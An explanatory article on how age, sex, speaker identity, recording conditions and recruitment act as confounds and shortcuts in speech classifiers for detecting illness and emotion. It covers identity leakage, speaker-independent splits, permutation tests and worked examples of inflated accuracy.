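# Age, sex, nationality, speaker identity and recording conditions as shortcuts in speech classifiers for health and emotion

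## How a speech classifier can be right for the wrong reason

A speech classifier is a computer program that assigns a recording of someone speaking to a category. Researchers have built them to detect Parkinson's disease, depression, dementia, COVID-19 and other illnesses, and to label the emotion in a voice. Speech is cheap to record, and illness often alters it. Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues (2026) write in *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* that 70% to 75% of Parkinson's patients have a speech disorder at some stage. But the patients in a dataset usually differ from the healthy volunteers in other ways too. They may be older, more of them may be men, or a different clinic may have recorded them. Each of these differences affects the audio, and a classifier can use those effects to separate the two groups while detecting little or nothing of the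 disease.

### From a recording to a score

Most systems work in two stages. First, software turns the recording into a fixed-length list of numbers. These may be acoustic features that phoneticians designed, such as pitch and loudness, or an embedding, which is how a large pretrained speech model such as Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 represents the recording internally. A second, much smaller program, the classifier itself, then learns from labelled examples to turn that list into a score, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or a no.

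Paterson, Moor and Cutillo (2024), in *A Classification Benchmark for Artificial Intelligence Detection of Laryngeal Cancer*, trained classifiers to separate malignant and pre-malignant disease from benign voice disorders, using recordings of patients holding the vowel "ah" for one to three seconds. They compared a standard set of 88 acoustic features, a coarser description of the sound spectrum and a wav2vec 2.0 embedding, and trained three kinds of classifier on each. They held back about a third of the patients, 660 people, for testing. Only 25 of them had malignant disease, so a program that always answered "benign" would be right 96% of the time but miss every malignant case. They therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of cases the model gets right) and specificity (the share of controls it gets right), on which such a program scores 50%. Their best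 model using voice alone reached a balanced accuracy of 69.1%.

The other usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(s_\text{case} > s_\text{control}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_\text{case} = s_\text{control})$$

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The laryngeal model had an AUC of 0.76 on the held-out patients and 0.65 on recordings from a separate German collection. Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, warn that the AUC covers all possible thresholds, whereas a tool in use must apply one. A worse problem for the present subject is that both AUC and accuracy measure how well the scores agree with the labels, regardless of what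 in the audio produced the agreement.

### What else a voice carries

The vocal folds in the larynx vibrate to produce voiced sound, and their rate of vibration sets the pitch. The throat and mouth then strengthen certain frequencies, called resonances or formants. Sex affects both pitch and resonances. Gisladottir, Helgason and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence variants affecting voice pitch in humans*, recorded 12,901 Icelanders and found a typical reading pitch of 223 Hz for women in their twenties and 124 Hz for men. They cite a gap between the sexes of about five standard deviations, which leaves almost no overlap. Body size explains little of this gap. According to *Acoustic and perceptual evidence relevant to sexual selection in human voice dimorphism*, women's pitch is about 1.81 times men's, but men are only about 1.09 times as tall as women. *Development of voice perception is dissociated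 across gender cues in school-age children* notes that the female vocal tract is also around 20% shorter, which raises the resonances by some 3.6 semitones, or nearly a quarter in frequency.

Age has a weaker effect on the voice, and the effect differs by sex. In the Icelandic data, women's pitch falls to 197 Hz by the age of 60 and then levels off, while men's stays steady until about 60 and rises to 136.5 Hz by 90. Jitter, the variation in length from one cycle of the vocal folds to the next, and shimmer, the corresponding variation in amplitude, also change with age. Rojas, Kefalianos and Vogel, in *How does our voice change as we age?*, pooled measurements from 1,475 healthy adults over 50 and found higher percentage jitter and shimmer at 80–89 than at 60–69. The likely causes are physical. Dursun, Altuntaş and colleagues (2026), in *Presbylarynx Revisited*, describe vocal folds that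 thin and bow with age until they no longer close fully, but add that acoustic findings in older speakers vary with sex, speaking task, software and recording conditions.

Jitter and shimmer are also standard signs of illness. *Vocal Feature Changes for Monitoring Parkinson's Disease Progression*, a systematic review, reports that earlier studies found both to be higher in diseased voices than in healthy ones. A classifier given recordings of patients in their eighties and healthy volunteers in their sixties will detect higher jitter among the patients whether or not the disease contributed to it.

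Embeddings carry the same information in a form that is harder to interpret. Perez-Toro, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Speech Representations Preserve Regional Accent Across Read and Spontaneous Speech?*, computed Whisper embeddings for about 500 German speakers and trained small models to predict traits from them. The models predicted sex with a balanced accuracy of 0.99 and age with a mean error of 4.4 years. However, two thirds of the speakers were between 21 and 30, so guessing the same age for everyone would have given a mean error of only about 7 years. Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis (2026), in *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix*, tried a harder task, sorting volunteers' recordings into five age bands. Their best scores from three speech models ranged from 0.354 to 0.397, compared with 0.199 for random guessing. For sex, the scores ranged from 0.924 to 0.941. *Causally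 Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) cites an age error of roughly 4.9 years for embeddings designed to tell speakers apart, and also ranks gender as the easiest trait to predict, followed by accent and then age. Age estimates from embeddings are therefore only approximate, but an error of five years is still small enough to separate a group averaging 70 from a group averaging 50.

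### Confounds and shortcuts

A confound is a property of the speaker or the recording, other than the condition to be detected, that is associated with the label in the data and also affects the audio. In the diagram below, solid arrows show causes and the dotted line shows an association within the dataset.

```
condition ─────→ audio ─────→ score
    ┊              ↑
    ┊              │
confound ──────────┘
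```

The score should reflect the condition through the upper path. The lower path also predicts the label, but only while the association shown by the dotted line persists.

Age can become associated with a diagnosis in more than one way. *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) gives the example of a Parkinson's study that people join by smartphone. Age and disease are already associated because older age raises the risk of Parkinson's. Enrolment then distorts that association, because younger people are more comfortable with the technology and patients are more motivated to join than healthy people are. Even if age and disease were unrelated in the population, these differences in enrolment could make them related among the participants.

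If men get a disease more often than women, a classifier that uses the speaker's sex may be using real evidence. Ferrer and colleagues accept that such correlations need not be spurious, but they require an audio system to perform better than a system that receives only the speaker's characteristics. A doctor already knows the patient's age and sex, so a voice test that only detects these adds no information.

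A confound becomes a shortcut when a classifier has learned to use it in place of the condition. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, give a formal definition for detectors of synthetic speech, and it carries over to illness. Let $C$ be the confound, $Y$ the label, $Z$ the traces that the condition itself leaves in the audio, and $\hat{Z}$ the model's internal representation. They require two things:

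$$C \not\perp Y \ \text{ in the training data}, \qquad \hat{Z} \not\perp C \mid Z$$

A classifier can learn a shortcut when a confound correlates with the label and the representation holds more information about the confound than the genuine traces of the condition or emotion supply. This differs from ordinary domain shift, such as a new telephone codec, which makes the audio unfamiliar and degrades almost any model. A shortcut fails when the link between confound and label changes, even if the audio sounds the same.

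The second condition is probably too weak, because a model can encode a trait without using it. To show a shortcut, one needs evidence that the score itself depends on the confound. Bourrel and colleagues altered the internal activations of a speech recogniser until a simple classifier labelled 99.87% of the men's clips as women's, up from 8.09%. The recogniser's word error rate rose only from 36.76% to 36.88%. In the German accent study, Whisper's embeddings encoded age and sex, yet when Perez-Toro and colleagues subtracted both, the score for recognising nine regions changed by less than 0.02. Age and sex alone had predicted the region barely above chance, so a model could have gained little by using them.

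Information other than the illness can affect a classifier's score in three ways, each needing a different check. One is that the classifier recognizes the individual speaker. Many datasets contain several recordings of each person, or pieces of one long recording. If the same voice appears in both the training and test data, a classifier can match the voice and return that person's label. This is called identity leakage, and it can happen even when cases and controls are perfectly alike as groups. Keeping all of a speaker's recordings in either the training data or the test data prevents it.

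A classifier can rely on a group trait such as age even for people absent from its training data. If it has learned to treat old voices as cases, it will do so even when the training and test sets share no speakers. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (2026), on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, describes differences between subjects as the main threat in studies that compare patients with controls at a single point in time.

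Finally, a classifier can predict the diagnosis from differences between recording sessions. Ferrer and colleagues say it is rather common for medical datasets to contain controls recorded in one room and patients recorded in another, so that the microphone or background noise correlates with the diagnosis. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) reports that, across several clinical datasets, classifiers often performed well on segments with little or no speech.

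### One imbalance, worked through

Suppose a dataset has 100 cases and 100 controls, with men over-represented among the cases. The numbers are invented.

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Controls | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Suppose 80 of 100 cases are men and 70 of 100 controls are women. The rule "men are cases" then classifies 150 of the 200 people correctly, or 75%. Its AUC is also 0.75. A random case is a man and a random control is a woman with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and ties, which have probability 0.38 and count half, add 0.19. The rule contains no information about illness. A random split into training and test data would not expose it, because both parts would have roughly the same proportions of men and women among cases and controls. In a clinic where the disease was equally common in both sexes, the rule's balanced accuracy would drop to 50%.

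A weak but real sign of the illness, one that points the right way 60% of the time in both men and women, has an AUC of 0.60 on its own. Combining it with sex in the best possible way raises the AUC to 0.79, and a voice test with that score would look fairly good to a reader who saw only that number. But its yes-or-no decisions would be no better than those based on sex alone. Among the men in this table, cases outnumber controls by 8 to 3, so a man is still more likely to be a case even when the sign points to control. The most accurate classifier for these data therefore still calls every man a case and every woman a control. The sign would have to be right more than 73% of the time to change any of these decisions.

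Real imbalances can be milder. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) reports that 24 of the 63 women and 19 of the 79 men were depressed in the training data of DAIC-WOZ, a widely used set of interviews for detecting depression. A classifier that labelled every woman as depressed and every man as not depressed would have a balanced accuracy of 58% on this data.

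### Inflated accuracy and unequal accuracy

Accuracy is inflated when the overall figure is higher than the audible signs of the condition can justify. It is unequal when the classifier serves one group worse than another. The invented table shows both faults. None of the 75% accuracy comes from audible signs of the condition, and the rule finds all 80 sick men, misses all 20 sick women and raises a false alarm for all 30 healthy men. Accuracy broken down by sex would hide the unequal errors, since the rule is right for 73% of the men and 78% of the women. They show only when sensitivity and specificity are reported separately for each sex.

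*Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (2025) reports results for a wav2vec 2.0 model that resemble this pattern. The results are F1 scores, which combine how many cases a model finds with how many of its alarms are correct. For depressed speakers, F1 was 62% among women and 22% among men. For speakers without depression, it was 43% among women and 79% among men. A model that tended to label women's voices as depressed would produce such figures. A difference in how common depression was among the men and women tested would also produce part of this pattern, because F1 depends on prevalence.

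Accuracy can also differ between groups when the data are balanced. Akhaddar and colleagues balanced sex and disease status in subsets of four Parkinson's datasets, so that sex could not predict disease. Models trained on one sex still failed on the other, and in the larger dataset women's recordings were easier to classify than men's. The disease may sound different in men and women, or the same change may be harder to detect in a lower voice, and balancing the groups would fix neither problem.

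### Why deleting the age column leaves age in the audio

A classifier can still use age and sex as shortcuts when they are left out of its inputs, because the recording carries information about both. Young women's voices are about a hundred hertz higher in pitch than young men's, and jitter and shimmer can change with age.

In the training data for the laryngeal cancer models, men made up 32 of the 35 malignant cases. The best voice-only model, which received neither age nor sex, misclassified 54.7% of the men in the test set and 11.8% of the women. Paterson and colleagues attribute the difference to the imbalance between the groups and suggest that the audio features reveal sex indirectly. Based on their counts, the model wrongly flagged cancer in about 56% of the men with benign disorders and about 12% of the women. The patients it misclassified were also older, with a mean age of 55,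 compared with 46 for those it classified correctly. These results don't prove that the model used a shortcut, since men with benign disorders may have rougher voices for other reasons. But classifying every man as malignant and every woman as benign would have given a balanced accuracy of 74% on the same test patients, compared with 69.1% for the voice model. That comparison requires knowing each patient's sex, which is a good reason to keep it on file even when the classifier never receives it.

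## Keeping the same speaker out of training and test data

A dataset of 200 recordings may come from only 20 people, because clinics ask each patient for several vowels and sentences, and researchers often cut long interviews into short segments to get more training examples. Splitting these recordings at random is simplest, but it can put the same person in both the training and test data, which risks identity leakage.

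### How a random split rewards recognising people

*The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with four people and one feature, walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here because one patient is faster than one of the healthy people. A classifier diagnoses a new person correctly about half the time. Now suppose each person supplies ten measurements, nine of which are in the training data. Only one person walks at 0.4 metres per second, and that person is healthy, so the classifier gets that person's tenth measurement right. It gets everyone else right in the same way and reaches 100% accuracy. Any stable personal trait, such as nose length (the paper's example), would work equally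 well.

Voices differ in many more ways than walking speeds do, and segments of one interview also share a microphone, a room and often a topic. When each person contributes many segments, a random split will almost certainly put the same speaker in both the training and test data. DAIC-WOZ, the set of depression interviews, yields about 35 segments per participant in the experiment described below. If a random split puts 80% of them in the training data, a typical test segment has about 27 others from the same interview there.

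A speaker-independent split prevents this by assigning each person, with all their recordings, to either the training or the test data. Researchers have to split before they cut recordings into segments or add altered copies, and they need separate speakers for the validation set, the data on which they tune the model. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) follows this procedure. It also computes the average and spread of each feature from the training recordings alone, and weights each recording by $1/n_s$, where $n_s$ is the number of training recordings from that speaker, so that people with many recordings do not dominate.

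### What speaker overlap added on DAIC-WOZ

Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured the effect of speaker overlap while keeping the test set and the amount of training data fixed. They used 189 DAIC-WOZ participants and counted the 56 who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, a standard questionnaire, as depressed. They removed the interviewer's voice and the silences, then joined every five consecutive utterances into one of 6,545 segments.

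They then picked 38 speakers at random and divided each one's segments in half. One half, 714 segments in all, served as the test set for every model. Training Set A held 5,117 segments from the other 151 speakers. Training Set B was the same size, but the test speakers' remaining segments replaced 714 of those in Set A, so it included speech from every person in the test.

The team trained three kinds of model. Two used wav2vec 2.0, one taking the embedding from its last layer and the other a weighted sum of all its layers. The third combined XLS-R, a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0, with a standard set of acoustic features. They trained each kind with the pretrained network frozen (left unchanged) and again with it fine-tuned (adjusted during training). They then repeated everything with adversarial training, which penalises a model for keeping information about the speaker. The table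 gives percentages, with ordinary training before each slash and adversarial training after it.

| Model | Network | Accuracy, new speakers (Set A) | Accuracy, overlapping speakers (Set B) | Speakers identified (Set B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Frozen | 54.06 / 57.59 | 76.75 / 75.85 | 95.94 / 93.78 |
| wav2vec 2.0, last layer | Fine-tuned | 58.74 / 62.36 | 97.65 / 94.78 | 90.95 / 67.25 |
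| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Frozen | 64.47 / 55.90 | 76.26 / 79.55 | 96.22 / 89.36 |
| wav2vec 2.0, all layers | Fine-tuned | 70.31 / 66.57 | 98.31 / 96.49 | 94.96 / 88.66 |
| XLS-R with acoustic features | Frozen | 57.28 / 59.38 | 62.32 / 67.09 | 8.26 / 6.16 |
| XLS-R with acoustic features | Fine-tuned | 58.68 / 54.76 | 66.99 / 54.76 | 4.62 / 10.36 |

The fine-tuned last-layer model scored 97.65% when the training and test data shared speakers and 58.74% when they did not. The fine-tuned XLS-R model with adversarial training scored 54.76% in both conditions, and its F1 score matches that of a program that gives every segment the same label. Such a program could therefore score about 55% on this test set, only about four points below the last-layer model's score without shared speakers.

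The speaker-identification rates support the explanation that the models were recognising speakers. Guessing among 38 speakers would succeed 2.63% of the time. The wav2vec models trained in the ordinary way identified more than 90% of speakers and gained between 12 and 39 points from speaker overlap, while the corresponding XLS-R models identified fewer than 10% and gained only 5 to 8 points. But identifying speakers is not enough to produce a high score, since the frozen wav2vec models identified about 96% of them and reached only about 76% accuracy on depression. This is probably because a simple classifier on a frozen embedding must separate depressed from healthy speakers with one flat boundary, whereas fine-tuning can change the embedding so that such a boundary exists.

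Adversarial training removed only some of the speaker information. In the fine-tuned last-layer model, it cut speaker identification from 90.95% to 67.25%, still about 25 times the chance rate, and accuracy with speaker overlap stayed at 94.78%. On new speakers, it raised accuracy in three of the six comparisons and lowered it in the other three. With only 38 test speakers and one random division of the participants, changes of a few points could easily be chance, but a 39-point drop is much harder to explain that way.

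Yeh and colleagues conclude that signs of depression and speaker identity are deeply entangled in these models. The experiment shows only that the models relied on familiar speakers when they could and learned little that carried over to new ones. This could also happen if 151 speakers are too few to learn from. Each participant gave only one interview, so the models may have recognised the session as well as the voice. Yeh and colleagues compare the overlap condition to diagnosing a returning patient, but a returning patient would come on another day, perhaps in a different mood and room.

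### Measuring leakage by shuffling whole speakers

The DAIC-WOZ experiment needed specially built training sets. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, offer a test that works on any dataset in which each person has several recordings and one diagnosis. It measures how well a classifier can predict diagnoses that are pure invention:

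1. Split the recordings at random into training and test data, ignoring who is speaking, and keep this split throughout.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the speakers. Each speaker receives one made-up diagnosis, which applies to all of that person's recordings.
3. Train the classifier on the training recordings with the made-up diagnoses, and compute its AUC on the test recordings, also with the made-up diagnoses.
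4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 1,000, to obtain a distribution of AUCs.
5. Train the classifier once with the true diagnoses and compare its AUC with that distribution.

A data set might have eight speakers, four of them cases, with two recordings each. One shuffle of the speakers' labels might turn speakers 2 and 3 from cases into controls and speakers 5 and 8 from controls into cases. The new labels have no systematic connection with the disease. But speaker 2 is now a control in both the training and the test data, so a classifier that recognises speaker 2's voice will still predict the shuffled label correctly.

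If recognising speakers does not help, the AUCs from the shuffled data centre on 0.5. If it does, they centre higher, and their median is a direct measure of identity leakage. The true diagnoses add something only if they produce a higher AUC than most shuffles do. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that did at least as well as the true diagnoses:

$$p = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{\text{AUC}_b^{*} \ge \text{AUC}_\text{true}\}$$

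The team applied the test to mPower, a study in which people with and without Parkinson's disease recorded their voices and tapped on their phone screens. They chose 11 men with the disease and 11 men of the same ages without it, each with at least 100 recordings. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, used 13 voice features. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2017), an earlier and more technical account, reports an AUC of 0.952 with the true diagnoses and a median AUC of 0.954 with made-up ones (p = 0.58). The high AUC was therefore no evidence that the classifier had detected Parkinson's disease. When the team split the data by speaker instead, there was again no evidence that the voice classifier had detected it (p = 0.72).

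With tapping, the made-up diagnoses again produced high AUCs, but the true diagnoses produced higher ones (p = 0.014), so the classifier had learned something about the disease as well as about the people. The evidence that it had learned about the disease was weaker under a speaker-independent split (p = 0.055).

Leakage shrank as the number of people grew, because one voice among 240 is harder to recognise than one among 22. In the largest voice group, classifiers began to perform better with the true diagnoses than with the made-up ones, although none of 30 random splits gave a p-value below 0.05. Two small public collections of Parkinson's recordings, with 32 and 40 speakers, also showed leakage.

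A negative result on this test does not prove that the voice carries no sign of the disease. Thirteen features may not capture it, and when made-up diagnoses already give an AUC of 0.95, the true ones can do only slightly better. The test also requires each person to have a single label, which rules out most emotion data.

### Emotion corpora in which every actor plays every emotion

Much research on emotion uses acted corpora, in which a few people perform a fixed list of emotions. Wong, Talat and colleagues (2026), in *Unrequited Emotions*, surveyed 88 papers on recognising emotion from speech and found six datasets that were each used in at least five papers. Four of the six contain acted speech. The most popular, IEMOCAP, appeared in 41% of the papers.

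A random split is tempting with these corpora because each clip has its own label, which makes the clip seem like the natural unit to divide. The corpora also have very few speakers (24 in RAVDESS, 10 in EMO-DB and 4 in SAVEE), so holding some out removes a large share of the data from training.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) evaluated seven models from five published papers on all three corpora, once with a random split and once with separate speakers. Accuracy was lower with separate speakers in all 21 comparisons, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The table shows accuracy with the random split and then with separate speakers for five of the models. The other two are variants of the convolutional network and had similar results.

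| Model | Altered copies of clips | RAVDESS | EMO-DB | SAVEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | No | 84.7 → 70.8 | 96.8 → 89.9 | 84.4 → 58.8 |
| Recurrent network with attention | No | 74.2 → 52.1 | 79.0 → 60.0 | 64.4 → 33.0 |
| Transformer on spectrogram images | No | 52.4 → 38.5 | 61.7 → 53.4 | 54.9 → 33.1 |
| EmoFormer | Yes | 91.5 → 55.2 | 93.4 → 64.2 | 89.1 → 29.6 |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 84.7 → 36.9 | 92.5 → 54.9 | 88.1 → 25.0 |

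Guessing would score 12.5% on RAVDESS and 14.3% on the other two datasets. The original paper reported an average of 91.9% on EMO-DB for the convolutional network and its variants. Baah-Mensah and Owusu got 92.2% with a random split but 54.4% when the training and test data had no speakers in common, which suggests that the published figure depended on how the data were split.

They attribute the drops to memorised speakers, but this cannot fully explain them. Knowing the speaker reveals the label in a depression dataset, but it reveals almost nothing about the emotion in an acted corpus, where each actor performs every emotion. A model can still learn how a particular actor sounds when angry, which helps little with other speakers. *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG* found the same distinction in recordings of brain activity. Putting the same people in both training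 and test data inflated accuracy for both Alzheimer's disease and seizures, but more for Alzheimer's, where each person has one label, than for seizures, where the label changes within a person.

Altered copies of clips probably explain part of the drop. Some of the original papers enlarged their datasets by adding noise to each clip, shifting its pitch or stretching it in time. They did this before splitting the data, so a clip could be in the training data while its altered copy was in the test data. Models with such copies lost 29 to 63 points, compared with 7 to 31 for models without them. The two groups also differ in design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

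Having few speakers also lowers scores on held-out speakers. On SAVEE, holding out one speaker leaves at most three for training, and a model trained on three people may fail on a fourth even if it would do well after training on a hundred. Saeb and colleagues showed this effect with phone motion data from 30 people who each performed six activities. When they split the data by person, the error rate was 27% with two people and about 7% with 30 people and the most training data. With a random split, it was about 2% throughout. But more speakers do not always close the gap. On EARS, a corpus with 107 speakers, EmoFormer's score still fell from 80.4% to 49.6% when the test speakers were kept out of training.

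### Small studies and high accuracies

If leakage is strongest when there are few speakers, small studies should report higher accuracy than large ones. Berisha, Krantsevich and colleagues found this pattern in dementia research in their 2022 paper *Are reported accuracies in the clinical speech machine learning literature overoptimistic?* They gathered 77 studies from three earlier reviews and fitted a regression to 59 classifiers. Reported accuracy fell by 0.04 for each unit increase in the logarithm of sample size. If the logarithm is natural, that is about nine percentage points for a tenfold increase in participants. In properly tested models, more training data should raise accuracy or at least not lower it.

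Berisha and colleagues propose two causes. Researchers with little data may overfit, for instance by choosing features on the full dataset, including the test speakers. Small test sets also give erratic results, and the better ones are more likely to be published. Identity leakage would produce the same slope, but the regression did not account for how each study split its speakers, so it cannot show how much leakage contributed. A follow-up, *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024), describes similar trends in studies of brain disorders and autism and also points to overfitting and publication bias.

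A newer survey, *The Illusion of Detection* by Sha, Qualter and colleagues, examined the data splits in 25 studies of depression detection from audio, 20 of which used DAIC-WOZ. Sha and colleagues judged that 12 had leaked data between training and test sets or were at high risk of having done so. Some of these judgements rest on thin evidence, such as training and validation curves that look suspiciously alike. The flagged studies also did not report much better results than the rest. The values Sha and colleagues list for Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) average 0.57 for the 12 flagged studies and 0.56 for the other 13. Some of the 13 may have leaked data without reporting it, or other faults may have inflated their results by as much.

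In their own experiment, Sha and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each recording the label of the most similar recordings in the training data. Letting the same speakers appear in both training and test data raised its sensitivity from 0.42 to 0.60 and Youden's J from 0.11 to 0.28. Accuracy rose only from 0.65 to 0.67, so a reader looking only at accuracy would have missed most of the effect.

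Reviews of other conditions find that many papers do not make clear whether they kept speakers separate. *Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson’s Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* (Sedigh Malekroodi, Lee and Yi, 2025) covered 69 studies. Only eight tested by leaving out one person or one recording at a time, though others may have kept speakers apart in larger groups. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026) reports that speech studies rarely state whether they kept participants separate, and that several report very high accuracy on a single dataset without mentioning any safeguard.

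### When the patient is already known

Some researchers do not accept that overlap is a mistake. The paper by Saeb and colleagues prompted a published exchange, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). In it, Max Little, who has worked extensively on Parkinson's voice data, argued that splitting by person can also distort the result, by making a model perform worse than it could. People differ so much that leaving some out makes the training data unlike the test data, and the model may miss part of the pattern. On this view, a gap between the two kinds of split may come from underfitting, so it does not prove leakage. Little also argued that a random split can be statistically valid if each person's recordings vary independently around that person's own average, because the training and test recordings are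 then independent of one another even though they cluster by person.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated almost exactly that situation in their 2017 paper. They gave each of 20 simulated people a different average, varied each person's recordings independently around it, and gave the disease no effect. A random split still produced an AUC of 0.89, so leakage can occur even when a person's recordings vary independently. Underfitting cannot explain the mPower voice result either, because a lack of training data under the stricter split would not enable a model to predict made-up diagnoses under the random one. But the underfitting that Little described does occur. In the tapping data, classifiers trained and tested on different people detected the disease more reliably as the number of people grew.

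Gaël Varoquaux, another reviewer of the original paper, argued that the way to split the data should depend on the tool's intended use. A tool for diagnosing new patients should be tested on new people, but one that follows a single patient over months may legitimately learn what is normal for that patient. Leaving that patient out of the training data would test the tool on a task it will never perform. Saeb and colleagues agreed, but pointed out that a random split is wrong even for the second kind of tool because it ignores the dates of the recordings. The model may then use a recording from June to estimate the patient's condition in May. In a fair test, the model is trained on earlier recordings and tested on later ones.

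The disagreement still affects published results. Essam, Balat and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive regression model for Parkinson’s disease diagnosis from speech signals*, predicted scores on the UPDRS, a scale of Parkinson's severity, from 5,875 home recordings of 42 patients over six months. Their abstract describes a subject-independent split and reports an $R^2$ of 0.999 for the motor score, so the predictions account for 99.9% of the variation and a typical error is about 3% of the scores' standard deviation. But for patients absent from the training data, the mean error was 7.21 points on the motor scale and 9.12 on the total scale. Essam and colleagues defend the difference by saying that the model is meant for monitoring patients whose recordings are already in its training data.

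That defence would be stronger if the data were split by date and the model were compared with a program that repeats each patient's last known score. Severity changes slowly, so that program will usually be close. A monitoring model is useful only if it does better, above all at detecting when a patient gets worse.

### What a speaker-independent split leaves in place

Separating speakers does not remove group differences such as age. If the patients in a dataset are older than the controls, they will be older in both the training and test data. Little gave this example in the 2017 exchange and warned that readers might trust a result from such data because the researchers had split it by person.

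The permutation test has the same limitation. Shuffling diagnoses among speakers breaks the link between diagnosis and age as well as the link between diagnosis and disease. A classifier that relied on age would therefore have a higher AUC on the true diagnoses than on the shuffled ones, and would appear to detect the disease. Chaibub Neto and colleagues matched their participants by age for this reason. They also used only men, because too few women had contributed enough recordings. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* separates speakers carefully but still warns that age and sex may have influenced its results.

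When datasets are combined, a classifier can gain accuracy by recognising which dataset a recording comes from, even if no speaker appears in both the training and the test data. *A corpus-only AUC diagnostic for pooled speech-based depression detection* (2026) points out that datasets differ in language, recording conditions and the share of participants who are depressed. If 60% of the speakers in one dataset are depressed and 20% in another, a classifier can use the differences in language and recording conditions to identify the dataset, and so predict which speakers are more likely to be depressed.

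## Checking who was recorded and how they were recruited

Once the speakers are separate, the next check is to compare the people with each label. Researchers can do this without audio, before they train anything.

### What to put in the table

For each label, researchers should count people rather than recordings, by age group, sex, first language and country. They should also count how many people report symptoms and how many joined the study through each recruitment channel, such as a clinic or an advertisement. The counts should include people whose details are missing.

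Age and sex together can predict the label even when the groups match on each separately. For example, if the patients are old women and young men, and the controls are young women and old men, both groups can have the same average age and the same share of women. Some datasets don't even report the speakers' sex. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) cites a survey of 66 open speech corpora, more than a third of which lacked this information.

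*Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning* (Pigoli, Baker and colleagues, 2022) makes such a comparison for recordings that the UK Health Security Agency collected to find out whether audio can reveal COVID-19. Some participants came from NHS Test and Trace, which tested people who had symptoms, had met an infected person or had a positive rapid test. The others came from REACT-1, a survey that tested random samples of the population. The table covers the 37,018 people with complete data.

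| | Tested positive | Tested negative |
|---|---|---|
| Came through Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| Came through REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |
| Reported symptoms | 12,753 | 5,548 |
| Reported no symptoms | 446 | 18,271 |

Guessing that everyone from Test and Trace was infected and that nobody from REACT-1 was would be correct for about 97% of these people. The recruitment channel can't be heard directly in a recording, but the two channels supplied different kinds of people. About 95% of the Test and Trace participants reported symptoms, compared with 22% of the REACT-1 participants. The median age of infected participants was also 12 years lower than that of uninfected participants. Women outnumbered men by 6,426, but they were the majority in both groups, so sex was not a confound here. Smoking, height, weight and other respiratory conditions did not differ noticeably either.

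Part of the imbalance came from how the study recruited people. At first it contacted Test and Trace users only after they tested positive. People with symptoms who tested negative also took part much less often than those who tested positive. Pigoli and colleagues advise future studies to watch for such gaps during recruitment, while they can still invite more people from underrepresented groups.

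Language and country can predict a label in the same way. Pigoli and colleagues criticise an early COVID-19 study for choosing its uninfected participants from countries where infection was rare, because a classifier could then predict the label from a speaker's native language. The problem is worse when one country supplies only patients, as in a dataset discussed in the next section.

### How enrolment creates an association

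The way a study recruits people can link age to illness, as in the smartphone study of Parkinson's disease, and the link can be strong. In an invented example, a town has 10,000 people, half of them under 40, and 10% of each age group is infected, so age and infection are unrelated. A study recruits infected people through a phone app, and 40% of those under 40 and 10% of the older ones join. It recruits uninfected people by post, and 2% of those under 40 and 8% of the older ones reply.

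| | Under 40 | 40 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, in the town | 500 | 500 |
| Uninfected, in the town | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| Infected, in the study | 200 | 50 |
| Uninfected, in the study | 90 | 360 |

A rule that labels every younger person infected and every older person uninfected would be right for 80% of both the infected and the uninfected participants. In the town, the same rule would be right half the time.

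The odds ratio measures this distortion. It is the odds of infection among younger people divided by the odds among older people, and it equals 1 when age and infection are unrelated. Let $s$ be the share of each group that enrols, with the first subscript 1 for infected people and the second 1 for younger people. Then

$$\text{OR}_\text{study} = \text{OR}_\text{town} \times \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00}}{s_{10}\,s_{01}} = 1 \times \frac{0.40 \times 0.08}{0.10 \times 0.02} = 16$$

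If younger people were twice as likely as older people to join, among both the infected and the uninfected, the fraction would equal 1. A study can therefore recruit far more patients than healthy people, or far more young people than old, without linking illness to age. The link appears when how much more likely one age group is to join than the other depends on whether people are ill.

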